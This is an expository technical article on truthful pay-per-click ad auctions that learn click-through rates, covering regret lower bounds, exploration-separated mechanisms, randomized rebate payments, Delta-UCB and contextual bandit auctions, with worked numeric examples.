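Two papers at the same conference in July 2009 returned to pay-per-click advertising, where the seller can count the clicks itself. They examine how much an exactly truthful auction must lose while it learns the click-through rates. Both use the strictest standard of truthfulness, under which an honest bid is best for an advertiser whatever the sequence of clicks.

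### Two kinds of regret

Let v_i be advertiser i's value per click and r_i its click-through rate, so that one showing of its ad is worth r_i × v_i on average. In the running example these products are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C.

Devanur and Kakade measure revenue regret against T times the second-highest r_i × v_i, which is the expected revenue of a second-price auction with known click-through rates. They reject the benchmark of T times the highest r_i × v_i. No auction can guarantee that much revenue, even in a single sale with known click-through rates, because the seller doesn't know the values.

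Babaioff and colleagues measure welfare regret. Their benchmark always shows the ad with the highest r_i × v_i, and the regret is the expected value lost by showing other ads.

Welfare regret leaves out the price, so a seller who gave A every round for free would have no welfare regret. Revenue regret leaves out the advertisers' gains. Babaioff and colleagues argue that a platform should care about welfare because it competes with other platforms for advertisers. Welfare regret can also be compared directly with the regret of bandit algorithms, because welfare equals the algorithm's total reward. To make a similar comparison for revenue, Devanur and Kakade imagine advertisers who pay their full value for every click. A good bandit algorithm would then lose only about √(nT) against the highest possible revenue.

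### Free trials first, sales afterwards

The two papers arrived at almost the same mechanism. Babaioff and colleagues call it "naive" and Devanur and Kakade call it a "strawman". It has two phases:

1. The seller shows each ad N times in a fixed order and charges nothing.
2. It estimates the click-through rates from these trials and never updates them. In every remaining round, it shows the ad with the highest score, which is the bid times the estimated rate. The winner pays for each click the second-highest score divided by its own estimated rate.

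The price is the winner's critical payment. Suppose the trials give estimates of 0.09 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.05 for C. If all three bid honestly, their scores are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.30. A wins and pays 0.63/0.09 = 7 per click, for a gain of 1 per click. Any other bid above 7 would give A the same result, and any bid below 7 would lose.

If bad luck in the trials lowers A's estimate to 0.07, its honest score is only 0.56 and B wins. A could still win by bidding more than 9, but it would then pay 9 per click for clicks worth 8. Honest bidding is therefore best for A with either estimate.

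The general proof works the same way. Bids don't affect which ads the seller shows in the trials, so they don't affect the estimates. Each ad's weight w_i is already fixed when the seller starts using the bids, and advertiser i's price per click is the highest rival score divided by w_i. Advertiser i's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays per click, so honest bidding is best for the same reason as in a single second-price auction.

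The argument holds even if the weights are inaccurate. Devanur and Kakade use upper confidence bounds as weights instead of plain averages, which helps keep the second-highest score from being too low. They also let values and bids change from round to round and run a new auction in each exploitation round. The mechanism is still truthful because no bid affects a later round.

### What the trials cost

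The two-phase mechanism is a form of explore-then-commit, and the earlier balance between trials and errors also shows how its regret depends on n. With the highest value per click set to 1, the trials lose at most nN and the errors in the estimates can cost about T/√N. The two losses balance when

nN = T/√N, so N = (T/n)^(2/3) and nN = n^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

For a million rounds and three advertisers, N is about 4,800 and the regret is about 14,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same estimate, a good bandit algorithm has regret √(nT), or about 1,700. Devanur and Kakade call the extra factor of T^(1/6) the "price of truthfulness". This factor is 10 at a million rounds, but the ratio of the two regrets here is slightly lower because the two formulas depend differently on n.

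Babaioff and colleagues include a logarithmic factor in the length of the trial phase. In the running example, their formula gives each ad about 11,500 trials, so the free phase lasts about 34,600 rounds. This phase reduces welfare by about 8,100 and revenue by about 20,800. A almost certainly wins the remaining rounds, because its lead of 0.2 over B is about eight times the typical error in the difference between their scores.

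The price is less reliable, typically off by about 3% because of the combined errors in the estimates for A and B. Since the seller never updates the estimates, the error lasts for the other 965,000 rounds and can raise or lower total revenue by about 19,000. Overcharges and undercharges nearly cancel on average, so expected regret hardly reflects this risk.

### The price depends on clicks nobody saw

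Both papers prove that an exactly truthful auction has to ignore the clicks from 965,000 rounds, even though doing so looks wasteful. The proof begins with the price.

For a given sequence of clicks, let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser would receive if it bid x. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1981, for single-item auctions, that truthfulness leaves the seller essentially one choice of payment. Applied to clicks, and with no charge to an advertiser that values them at zero, the payment for a bid b is

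P(b) = b × C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx.

For each click, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won it. Suppose an advertiser would get 100 clicks with a bid of 6 or more, 40 with a bid between 3 and 6, and none below 3. If it bids 8, it pays 3 for each of 40 clicks and 6 for each of the other 60, a total of 480.

The seller therefore has to know what would have happened if the advertiser had bid less. In an auction that learns, this can depend on clicks that never had a chance to occur. Consider an auction with two rounds and the following rule:

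- If A bids at least 4, it gets both rounds.
- If A bids less than 4, B gets round 1. If a user clicks on B's ad, B gets round 2 as well. Otherwise A gets round 2, provided that it bid at least 2.

Suppose A bids 8 and users click on its ad in both rounds. The first click costs 4. The second costs 4 if users would have clicked on B's ad in round 1, and 2 if they would have ignored it, since a bid of 2 would then have been enough. A owes either 8 or 6 in total, but the seller can't find out which because it showed A's ad in round 1.

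No fixed charge solves the problem. If the seller charges 8, an advertiser with a value of 5 per click gains 2 by bidding honestly. But if users would ignore B's ad, the advertiser could gain 3 by bidding 3, because it would get one click for 2. If the seller charges 6 and a user would click on B's ad, an advertiser with a value of 3.5 gains nothing by bidding honestly but could gain 1 by bidding 4. Any charge between 6 and 8 can make underbidding profitable for some values and overbidding profitable for others.

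Similar information gaps occur outside advertising. In *Single-Call Mechanisms*, Wilkens and Sivan (2010) give the example of an auction that buys the shortest path through a network, where truthful payments depend on the lengths of paths the buyer didn't choose.

### A claim of truthfulness that failed

An earlier auction had this problem too. Gonen and Pavlov (2007), in *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism*, proposed testing all the ads in turn and dropping an ad once its score trails the leader's by more than a margin that shrinks as the tests accumulate. The last ad left gets all the remaining rounds. When a user clicks on the leading ad, its advertiser pays the second-highest score divided by the leading ad's estimated click-through rate. They claimed that this auction was truthful both with high probability and in expectation.

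An advertiser can gain by overbidding to get a rival dropped early. Suppose A values a click at 7 instead of 8, B bids 3, and the margin is currently 0.15. After 100 trials each, A has 10 clicks and B has 20, so both estimates are exactly right. If A bids 7, its score is 0.70 and B's is 0.60. The gap is smaller than the margin, so the tests continue, and B gets half of the next rounds and may still overtake A. If A bids 8, its score is 0.80 and the seller drops B. A then gets all the remaining rounds at 6 per click and gains 1 on each click.

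Gonen and Pavlov recognised that an advertiser could profit by lying when the seller badly misjudges a click-through rate, and they argued that more testing would make such errors as rare as they liked. But the lie in this example is profitable even though the estimates are correct. Their proof covers an advertiser that overbids to stay in the tests longer, but not one that overbids to push a rival out. They also assumed that an auction that is truthful in each round must be truthful overall, which is false here because a bid affects which ads the seller keeps testing.

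Devanur and Kakade pointed out that the only set of prices that would make this auction truthful depends on unobserved clicks. In the example, the right price for A depends on how B would have done in the tests it missed. Gonen and Pavlov (2009) repeated the claim in *Adaptive incentive-compatible sponsored search auction*, the same year the two lower-bound papers appeared. Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2018) note in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* that both lower-bound papers contest it.

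### Rounds that teach cannot also sell

Babaioff and colleagues turn the problem of unseen clicks into a general theorem. They call a round influential if its click result could change who gets a later round. With two advertisers and some mild conditions, a deterministic auction can be exactly truthful only if it meets two requirements, and whenever it meets them some payment rule makes it truthful:

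- An advertiser that raises its bid never loses a round it would otherwise have won.
- The auction is exploration-separated, so bids have no effect on who gets an influential round.

To see why the second requirement is necessary, suppose that bids decide who gets some influential round. A wins the round with a high bid, and B wins it if A bids less. When A bids high, its payment depends on the clicks it would have received with lower bids, which depend on whether B's ad would have been clicked in that round. The seller never showed B's ad, so it has to charge A the same amount in both cases, even though truthfulness requires different payments. The effects at different lower bids can't cancel out, because the first requirement ensures that a click on B's ad would move A's later allocation in the same direction at all of them.

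The theorem applies whatever the seller is trying to maximize. Later work confirmed that the obstacle is the clicks the seller can't observe. In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) constructed a deterministic allocation rule with regret of order √T under which a higher bid never brings an advertiser fewer clicks. The seller could calculate truthful payments for this rule if it could see every click that would have happened.

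### From separation to a lower bound

To turn separation into a bound on welfare regret, we first need to know how many learning rounds the seller needs. Suppose two advertisers have the same value per click, their click-through rates are 0.50 and 0.51, and there are a million rounds. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 trials. A seller with far fewer learning rounds can't reliably tell which ad is better, so in at least one of the possible cases it will show the worse ad in a substantial share of the rounds. Each such showing loses 0.01, so the seller's regret is of order 10,000.

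A seller that does hold 10,000 learning rounds can have high regret in a different market. Suppose both click-through rates are 0.50, but one advertiser bids twice as much as the other. Once the seller knows the rates are about equal, it is clear that the higher bidder should win. But the seller can't use the bids to shorten the learning phase, so it still holds all 10,000 rounds. Each time it shows the lower bidder's ad, it loses a quarter of the higher bid. If the lower bidder gets a fair share of the rounds, the regret is again of order 10,000.

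For general T, the difference in the first market is T^(−1/3) and both losses are of order T^(2/3). Babaioff and colleagues extend the argument to n advertisers and prove a lower bound on regret of order n^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for every deterministic exploration-separated auction. The two-phase mechanism's regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

UCB avoids the dilemma because it uses the bids to decide how long to test each ad. When the bids make one ad clearly better, it soon stops testing the other. It tests both for a long time only when their scores are close, and then each wrong choice adds little regret.

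Devanur and Kakade's bound for revenue uses a similar argument. Bids can't influence who gets a learning round, so the winner would have got it with any bid, however low, and truthfulness requires a price of zero. The auction therefore loses all of the benchmark revenue in each learning round.

With too few free rounds, the seller sets the wrong prices. Suppose A and B have equal scores, so that the second-price benchmark equals the full value of each showing. If the seller underestimates B's click-through rate, A wins and pays too little. If the seller overestimates it, B wins and its price per click is too low, because the seller divides A's score by an inflated rate. Revenue falls in both cases, roughly in proportion to the error. A seller that can't tell a rate of 1/2 + T^(−1/3) from one of 1/2 − T^(−1/3) loses revenue of order T^(2/3) in at least one of the two cases. (Devanur and Kakade's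 shorter first proof uses unequal scores and sets the benchmark at the higher one instead of the second-highest, so the result rests on their second proof, which uses equal scores.)

This bound holds even if the seller takes all bids at the start and waits until the end to calculate payments. It also holds if the auction allows a small constant probability that the clicks make lying worthwhile, instead of being truthful for every click sequence.

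### The conditions behind the bound

Both papers assume that the seller shows an ad in every round. Their main results also require the auction to be scale-free, meaning that the allocation stays the same if every advertiser multiplies its bid by the same number. For two advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues prove a bound of order T^(2/3) without this condition.

They also exclude auctions that depend on exact ties. They describe a two-round auction in which the click in round 1 matters only if the two bids are identical. This auction is truthful without being exploration-separated, because what happens at a single bid does not change the integral in the payment formula.

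With three or more advertisers, truthfulness requires only a weaker form of separation. If a round's click could affect an advertiser's later allocation, that advertiser must not be able to win the round by raising its bid. To get the regret bound, Babaioff and colleagues add a condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. A change in A's bid may win or lose a round for A, but it may not move a round from B to C. In 2013 they still listed it as an open question whether the bound holds without this condition.

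The two-advertiser bound does not automatically carry over to three advertisers. The natural proof would add a dummy advertiser, whose ad nobody clicks, to two real ones and run a three-advertiser auction. But whenever that auction picks the dummy, the seller has to show one of the real ads instead, and these extra showings can make lying worthwhile.

Randomisation doesn't help if the auction has to be truthful for every outcome of the seller's coin tosses. Each outcome then gives a deterministic truthful auction, but the bound for these auctions doesn't immediately extend to the mixture, since each could do badly in a different market. Babaioff and colleagues extend it to mixtures of exploration-separated auctions by drawing the market at random from their list of hard cases. Every auction in the mixture has high average regret over the list, so the mixture does too, and its regret must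 be high in at least one market.

Search pages usually have several ad slots. Devanur and Kakade say that regret stays at order T^(2/3) if click-through rates fall from one slot to the next by known factors. Das Sarma and colleagues find that without any known relation between slots, a truthful auction has regret of order T, so it loses a fixed share of welfare however long it runs.

### A clear winner helps less than it should

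If the best score exceeds the second-best by a fixed fraction g of the highest value per click, a bandit algorithm such as UCB can limit its regret to order (n/g) × log T while keeping its worst-case guarantee.

Exploration-separated auctions can't do this. Babaioff and colleagues prove that if such an auction's worst-case regret is at most of order T^γ, for some γ below 1, then its regret in markets with a clear gap g must be at least of order g × T^λ for every λ below 2(1 − γ). If the worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3), the regret with a clear gap is therefore nearly of order T^(2/3) as well. A seller who accepts worst-case regret of order T^0.9 could at best reduce the regret with a clear gap to about T^0.2, which still grows faster than any power of log T.

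The hard cases are markets in which the gap comes from the bids, as when two ads have almost equal click-through rates but one advertiser bids far more. The seller has to estimate the rates precisely in case the bids are close, and it can't stop testing early when the bids are far apart.

### When epsilon-greedy is exactly truthful

Whether epsilon-greedy is exactly truthful depends on which clicks the seller uses for its estimates.

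Suppose first that the seller bases its estimates only on clicks from exploration rounds, which are free to advertisers. In exploitation rounds, it runs the same weighted second-price auction as before. If the sequence of clicks and the seller's coin tosses are fixed, the estimates in every round are fixed too, whatever the advertisers bid. Each exploitation round is then a separate second-price auction with fixed weights, so an honest bid is a best choice in every round. This meets the strictest standard of truthfulness. The exploration rate may change over time, as long as the seller sets it without looking at the bids.

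Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2023), in *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms*, analyse this version with a constant exploration rate. They show that its welfare regret is of order n^(1/3) × T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it matches the lower bound as closely as the two-phase mechanism does. For a million rounds and three advertisers, the formula in their proof gives an exploration rate of about 7%. In the running example, exploration at that rate loses about 16,000 of welfare, twice as much as the two-phase mechanism's trials.

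In return, the free rounds are harder to exploit. Devanur and Kakade worry that advertisers could bid only while the ads are free and then leave. They suggest choosing the free rounds at random, as epsilon-greedy does, so that advertisers can't pick them out.

Random exploration also works when click-through rates aren't constant. Babaioff and colleagues adapt an existing bandit algorithm that divides the run into phases. It tries each ad once per phase, in a round chosen at random before the seller looks at the bids. In the other rounds, it picks ads at random with probabilities that favour high bids and past success, and it discards the resulting clicks. Its regret against the best single ad is of order (n log n)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), even if an adversary fixes all the clicks in advance. Bidding truthfully is best for every sequence of clicks, but only on average over the seller's random choices.

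Suppose the seller also learns from exploitation clicks, as standard epsilon-greedy does. Bids then affect which ads the seller learns about, and both of the theorem's requirements can fail. For example, let A's score be just below B's. B wins the next exploitation round, nobody clicks, B's score drops, and A wins the round after that. If A had bid slightly more, it would have won the first of these rounds. If nobody had clicked on its ad either, A's score would have dropped and B would have won the second. So by raising its bid, A can lose a round it would otherwise have won.

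Separation also fails, because A can outbid B for a round whose click result would have affected A's later chances. This violates even the weaker condition for three or more advertisers. So no payment rule based on the observed clicks makes this version truthful for every sequence of clicks, except in special cases where exploitation clicks can't change any later allocation.

Occasional exploration reduces the gain from lying but does not remove it. In the first section's two-round example, an advertiser with a new ad gained 0.072 on average by overbidding in round 1 to get the ad tested. If each round has a 10% chance of being an exploration round and the seller learns from every click, the same lie still gains about 0.055.

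Exact truthfulness therefore requires epsilon-greedy to discard most of its data. At the exploration rate of t^(−1/3), the seller ignores the clicks from about 985,000 of the first million rounds. It can't use those clicks to refine its prices either, because the allocation rule already determines the only truthful price.

Devanur and Kakade expected their method to yield a lower bound for the 2007 pay-per-action setting too, but they didn't derive one. They also left open whether regret could be lower if being truthful only had to be a best choice when the other advertisers are truthful.

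## 2010 to 2017: random payments and clear gaps as ways below that bound

The T^(2/3) bound applies to auctions that are truthful for every sequence of clicks and every outcome of the seller's coin tosses. In 2010, researchers achieved lower regret by requiring truthfulness only on average over the coin tosses. In 2017, others kept exact truthfulness and changed the definition of regret.

### A rebate in place of the unseen clicks

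The truthful payment for a bid b is b times the clicks received, minus the integral of the clicks the advertiser would have received at every lower bid. The seller can't observe that integral but can estimate it. The integral equals b times the average number of clicks over all bids between 0 and b, so b times the clicks at one randomly drawn lower bid is correct on average. An older technique found those clicks by running the allocation rule one extra time for each advertiser. This doesn't work in an ad auction, because the seller can't show different ads to the same users a second time.

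In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff and colleagues use the one real run as the sample. The seller chooses a small probability q and proceeds as follows:

1. With probability 1 − q, it leaves an advertiser's bid b alone. Otherwise it draws a lower bid b′ uniformly between 0 and b and treats b′ as if the advertiser had submitted it, which means lowering it again with probability q, and so on. It does this separately for each advertiser.
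2. It runs the learning algorithm once, for all T rounds, on the resulting bids.
3. At the end, an advertiser whose bid it left alone pays b per click. An advertiser whose bid it lowered pays b × (1 − 1/q) per click. This is a negative number, so the advertiser keeps the clicks and receives money as well.

The repeated lowering in step 1 solves a circular problem. Lowering bids at random changes the allocation rule, and the payments have to be right for the changed rule. Let C*(x) be the average number of clicks that a bid of x brings under the changed rule. Because the seller handles b′ exactly as it would a submitted bid, the clicks that follow a first draw of b′ average C*(b′). Compared with a full charge of b per click, the advertiser gets back b/q per click, and it does so with probability q. The average rebate is therefore

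q × (b/q) × (average of C*(x) for x between 0 and b) = ∫₀ᵇ C*(x) dx,

which is the integral that truthfulness requires.

### One bidder, two rounds

The two-round auction from the previous section shows the rebate at work. A bids 8 and should pay 6 if users would ignore B's ad and 8 if they would click on it. A bid of at least 4 gets A both rounds and two clicks. A bid between 2 and 4 gets it round 2 and one click, but only if nobody clicks on B's ad in round 1. With q = 1%, the possible outcomes are:

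| A's bid after step 1 | Probability | A's clicks | A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 8 | 99% | 2 | 16 |
| Lowered, but at least 4 | 0.50% | 2 | −1,584 |
| Between 2 and 4 | 0.25% | 1 if users ignore B's ad, otherwise 0 | −792 or 0 |
| Below 2 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |

A's average payment is 6.00 if users would ignore B's ad and 7.98 if they would click on it. The seller never needs to know which case it is in when it shows A's ad in round 1. In the third row it shows B's ad and sees the result, and that one outcome, multiplied by a large rebate, moves the average by the right amount. (The averages differ slightly from 6 and 8 because they are the truthful prices for the changed rule.)

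The rebates also remove the gain from underbidding. When users would ignore B's ad, an advertiser who values a click at 5 earns about 4 on average by bidding honestly and about 3 by bidding 3.

### Which learning algorithms qualify

The reduction works with any allocation rule that is monotone, meaning that a higher bid never brings an advertiser fewer clicks. Without monotonicity no payment rule is truthful, so the seller can't use the best available bandit algorithm unless it is monotone.

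UCB is monotone only on average over the clicks. Suppose each ad's click results are fixed in advance as a sequence, and the seller sees the next result each time it shows the ad. A higher bid can only bring A's showings forward, so by any given round the seller has seen at least as many results from the same sequence. But if the results are fixed by round instead, A may do better by losing round 1, when nobody would click, and winning round 2, when somebody would. The two models are equivalent on average when click-through rates are constant. Combining UCB with the reduction therefore makes truthful bidding a best choice only on average over both clicks and coin tosses.

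Babaioff and colleagues get truthfulness for every sequence of clicks with the deterministic rule from the previous section, which they call NewCB. It assigns the rounds to the ads in rotation and keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each ad's bid times click-through rate. The seller drops an ad when its upper bound falls below another ad's lower bound. Rounds that belonged to a dropped ad go to the first surviving ad on a fixed list, and the seller learns nothing from them. A surviving ad therefore has the same trials in the same rounds whatever anyone bids. Raising A's bid can only keep A in longer and get its rivals dropped sooner.

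Gonen and Pavlov's failed auction also dropped trailing ads, and A could gain by overbidding to push B out early. A can still push B out under NewCB, but with the rebates A pays the right price on average.

With q = 1/T, both UCB and NewCB keep their welfare regret of order √(nT log T) after the reduction. In markets where the best ad leads by a gap g, their regret is of order (n/g) × log T, which no deterministic exploration-separated auction can match while keeping its worst-case regret well below T.

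However, NewCB's published confidence margins are so wide that in the running example it would need about a million rounds to drop B and would lose about 110,000 of welfare in the process. The two-phase mechanism loses about 8,100. NewCB starts to do better in this example only at around 65 million rounds.

Slivkins (2011) posed the design of monotone learning rules as an open problem for bandit researchers in *Monotone Multi-Armed Bandit Allocations*. One unsettled case was the setting where an adversary fixes all the clicks in advance. Ordinary bandit algorithms have regret of order √T in this setting, but the best truthful mechanism known at the time had regret of order T^(2/3).

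### Who carries the risk

An honest advertiser never loses money under the reduction, because it never pays more than its bid for a click. But in 99 out of 100 runs of the two-round example, A pays 16 for clicks worth 16 and makes no profit. All of its average profit, about 8 or 10, comes from the rare rebates.

Over a long auction, the random payments become extreme. The seller decides once for the whole run, not once per round, whether to lower a bid. In the running example with a million rounds and q = 1/T, ignoring losses from learning, A's clicks are worth 800,000, and A almost always pays all of it. With a chance of about one in four million, the seller lowers A's bid but not below 6, so A still wins and receives about 800 billion. A's average profit is therefore 200,000, the same as in the benchmark. Few advertisers would regard this gamble as equivalent to the benchmark, and few sellers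 could pay 800 billion.

The seller can choose a larger q. The probability that the seller lowers any bid is at most nq, so the extra welfare loss is at most that share of the total. A q of order √(log T/(nT)), or about 0.002 here, leaves the order of the regret unchanged. With q = 0.001, the extra loss is at most 2,400, and A has a one in 4,000 chance of receiving about 800 million. Babaioff and colleagues suggest that a seller who runs many independent auctions can average out the risk. In this example, the seller would need about 44,000 auctions of a million rounds each to reduce the typical error in average revenue to 10%.

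The advertiser also has to trust the seller to lower bids at random as promised. A seller that secretly never lowered a bid would collect the full value of every click, and the advertiser would have little chance of noticing the absence of a one in 4,000 event.

A cleverer reduction could not make the average rebate smaller without lowering bids more often. Suppose an advertiser would get the same clicks at any bid. A truthful auction must charge it nothing, because otherwise the advertiser could pay less by bidding less. But when the seller leaves the bid alone, it has no evidence about lower bids and charges in full. It must return all that money on average in the few runs where it lowers the bid, so the net payment to the advertiser in those runs must average (1 − q)/q times the value of its clicks. The variance of the payment, relative to the square of that value, is also (1 − q)/q, so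 halving the probability of a lowered bid roughly doubles the variance.

Wilkens and Sivan generalized this to all reductions that run the allocation rule once and work for every monotone rule. Among those that leave every bid unchanged with probability at least (1 − q)^n, none has a lower variance or a smaller worst-case payment relative to the value of the clicks. The result requires that probability to be above 1/e (about 37%). It also holds if the seller instead sets a minimum share of welfare or revenue to preserve.

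This optimality holds in the worst case over all monotone rules. A reduction could do better for a particular rule, and a mechanism designed directly for ad auctions might not be a reduction. Babaioff and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off can't be improved for ad auctions with unknown click-through rates either. They leave open how much welfare a seller would have to give up to avoid rebates entirely.

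Wilkens and Sivan also built a version for VCG mechanisms, in which the bidders bear the risk. The seller leaves out each bidder with probability q. A bidder who stays in receives a payment equal to the others' total welfare, and one who is left out pays (1 − q)/q times that welfare. In a single sale of the running example with q = 1%, if the seller keeps B in, A usually gets the item for free, but one time in a hundred it gets nothing and owes 59.4. Its average payment is then 0.594, close to the second price of 0.6. An honest bidder gains on average but can lose heavily in any one sale.

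### A different definition of regret

Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, regard the variance of these payments as a serious deterrent and return to deterministic auctions. They object that the hard cases behind the T^(2/3) bound involve gaps between advertisers that shrink as T grows. They argue that real gaps rarely depend on T, and that choosing an advertiser almost as good as the best adds little regret.

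Their seller therefore sets a tolerance, Delta (unrelated to the estimation error Delta_t). Delta-regret is welfare regret that counts only the rounds won by advertisers whose expected value per showing is at least Delta below the highest.

Their mechanism, Delta-UCB, is the two-phase mechanism with a different stopping time. The seller shows the ads in rotation for free for

8 × n × v² × log T / Delta²

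rounds, where v is the highest possible value per click. It then sells the remaining rounds as in the two-phase mechanism, with upper confidence bounds as weights, so the auction is exactly truthful. After that many trials, the seller almost never picks an advertiser that trails by Delta or more, so practically all the Delta-regret comes from the free rounds, and it grows only as log T. The same holds with several ad slots if clicks fall from slot to slot by known factors.

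The free phase can be long even though its length grows only logarithmically. In the running example, with v = 8 and Delta = 0.2, which is just enough to separate A from B, the formula gives about 530,000 free rounds out of a million, 15 times as many as the two-phase mechanism uses. These rounds reduce welfare by about 124,000 and revenue by about 318,000.

### Whether Delta-UCB evades the bound

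Delta-UCB is deterministic and exploration-separated, so the lower bound applies to its ordinary regret. Suppose two advertisers both value a click at 8, and their ads are worth 0.800 and 0.795 per showing. Over a billion rounds with Delta = 0.2, each ad gets about 265,000 trials in the free phase, but the seller still has about a one in five chance of committing to the worse ad. In that case, the loss would reach about 5 million by the end, none of which would count as Delta-regret.

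More generally, estimates based on a number of trials proportional to log T have errors of order Delta/√(log T). If two ads differ by less than that, the mechanism chooses between them almost at random and never corrects a wrong choice. For a fixed Delta, ordinary worst-case regret therefore grows as T/√(log T), which is almost proportional to T and much faster than T^(2/3).

Delta-UCB has logarithmic ordinary regret whenever the best advertiser leads by at least Delta, so an earlier theorem by Babaioff and colleagues on markets with a clear gap implies that its worst-case regret can't be of order T^γ for any γ below 1.

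A seller who cares about ordinary regret could let Delta shrink as T grows. With values scaled so that v = 1, the free rounds lose on the order of n × log T / Delta², and the uncounted losses are at most Delta × T. The two balance when Delta is about (n × log T / T)^(1/3), which makes the total of order n^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. With this choice of Delta, the seller is running the two-phase mechanism and has the same regret.

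The 2017 result bounds a smaller quantity, so the lower bound still holds. The result can be useful to a seller who is indifferent to losing up to Delta per round, or who knows that the best advertiser leads by more than Delta. But the lead depends on the bids as well as the click-through rates, and the seller has to fix Delta without looking at the bids. Otherwise an advertiser could change the length of the free phase by bidding differently.

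Padmanabhan and colleagues also defend their definition by saying that UCB itself has regret proportional to T when the gap is 1/T. That can't be true of ordinary regret with two advertisers, because losing at most 1/T in each of T rounds totals at most 1. UCB's worst-case regret over all gaps is only of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Near-ties alone therefore don't explain the T^(2/3) bound, which also depends on the seller having to finish its trials whatever the bids are.

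## 2020 to 2024: ad auctions in which click rates depend on the user

So far, each ad in the running example has had a single click-through rate. Real rates depend on the user's query, device, location and past clicks, which bandit researchers call the context. Suppose half the users are on phones and half on desktops. The table gives the value of one showing of each ad, which still averages 0.80 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.30 for C.

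| User | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.12 × 8 = 0.96 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 |
| Desktop | 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 |

A seller who knows these rates shows A to phone users and B to desktop users. Welfare rises from 0.80 to 0.855 per round, but second-price revenue falls from 0.60 to 0.545 because the runner-up is worth only 0.45 on phones and slightly more than 0.60 on desktops.

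### Learning which rule to follow

A seller with thousands of possible contexts can't learn a click rate for each ad in each context. It can instead start with a list of rules that each pick an ad for every context, and learn which rule works best. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, did this for ordinary bandits, with regret of order T^(2/3) or better. Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to advertisers who bid.

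A list might have four rules: always show A's ad, always show B's, always show C's, or show A's on phones and B's on desktops. As in the auction without contexts, the seller explores at a constant rate and learns only from the free exploration rounds. One round can inform several rules, so a desktop user's click on B's ad counts for both "always B" and the split rule. The seller uses these counts to estimate how many clicks per round each ad would get under each rule. In an exploitation round, it multiplies each ad's estimate by its bid, adds up the results for each rule, and follows the rule with the highest total.

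If the estimates are exact and B and C bid honestly, A's bid has this effect:

| A's bid | Rule | A's clicks per round |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.75 | Always B | 0 |
| 3.75 to 9.375 | Split | 0.06 |
| Above 9.375 | Always A | 0.10 |

With an honest bid of 8, A gets the phone users, pays 3.75 per click and gains 0.255 per round. If A bid 10, it would get all the users, but the truthful price would average (0.06 × 3.75 + 0.04 × 9.375)/0.10 = 6 per click, and A would gain only 0.20 per round.

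The seller needs the click numbers in the last column to calculate that price of 6. It didn't need them in the auction without contexts, because an ad won either every exploitation round or none, and that auction was truthful even with inaccurate weights. Here, errors in the estimates make the prices slightly wrong, and even a small price error can make an advertiser's best bid very different from its true value. In an example by Xu and colleagues, with values between 0 and 1, shifting the prices by 0.001 makes 1 the best bid for an advertiser who values a click at 0.599, though the advertiser gains only 0.00006 by bidding 1 instead of its true value.

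Xu and colleagues therefore assume that advertisers are "α-rational", meaning that they bid honestly in any round where lying would gain them at most α. An advertiser can gain at most twice the error in the estimated clicks by lying, so advertisers bid honestly once the estimates are accurate enough. The welfare regret against the best rule is then of order n^(4/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithms, plus a smaller term for the early rounds that grows as α shrinks. The number of rules affects the regret only through a logarithm, so the main term would be about a fifth larger with a million rules than with four.

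The same error bound limits the total gain from misreporting to order T^(2/3), again up to logarithmic factors. This gain grows more slowly than T, so the mechanism is asymptotically incentive compatible relative to T, whatever the other advertisers bid.

The guarantees become meaningful only after many rounds. For three advertisers, four rules and a million rounds, the formula gives an exploration rate of 22%, and exploration alone loses about 63,000 of welfare. A seller who ignored contexts and explored at the simpler auction's rate of 7% would lose about 71,000 against the same benchmark, so using contexts is barely worthwhile at this scale. The theorem guarantees honest bidding within the million rounds only if α is at least 0.073, on a scale where the highest value per click is 1 and A's whole profit from an exploitation round is 0.032. These are worst-case bounds, and advertisers may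 well start bidding honestly sooner.

All of this assumes that advertisers bid without seeing the context. Xu and colleagues prove that if advertisers can see it, then for some lists of rules no payments make the auction truthful, even if the seller knows every rule's expected welfare. A higher bid from A can move the seller to a rule that brings A more clicks overall but shows B's ad to the current kind of user. If A can see that this kind of user has arrived, it does better to bid less. The problem disappears if the rules are nested for each ad, meaning that of any two rules, one shows the ad to every user the other does. The four rules above meet this condition.

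The context may also be private, in which case the seller has to ask for it. Hu and Duan (2025), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts*, study agents who each appear once and report their own features. Epsilon-greedy keeps those reports truthful but has high regret, while UCB doesn't keep them truthful. Hu and Duan's mechanism is truthful and reduces the regret to order log T.

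### False clicks

Xu and colleagues also let an attacker falsify the click results in up to C rounds. A seller who tests first and then commits is vulnerable to such an attacker. In the two-phase mechanism from 2009, each ad in the running example had about 11,500 trials. About 770 false clicks on B's ad during those trials would raise its estimated rate from 0.20 to 0.267, which would put its score above A's. B would then win all of the remaining 965,000 rounds, reducing welfare by about 193,000.

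Epsilon-greedy recovers from the same attack. The attacker has to choose its rounds before the seller's random draw, so a false click enters the data only if that round is an exploration round. By round t, false results make up on average at most C/t of B's trials, a share that shrinks as honest trials accumulate. With 770 false clicks, the estimate could stay wrong enough to matter for at most about 11,500 rounds, which would mean a loss of about 2,300.

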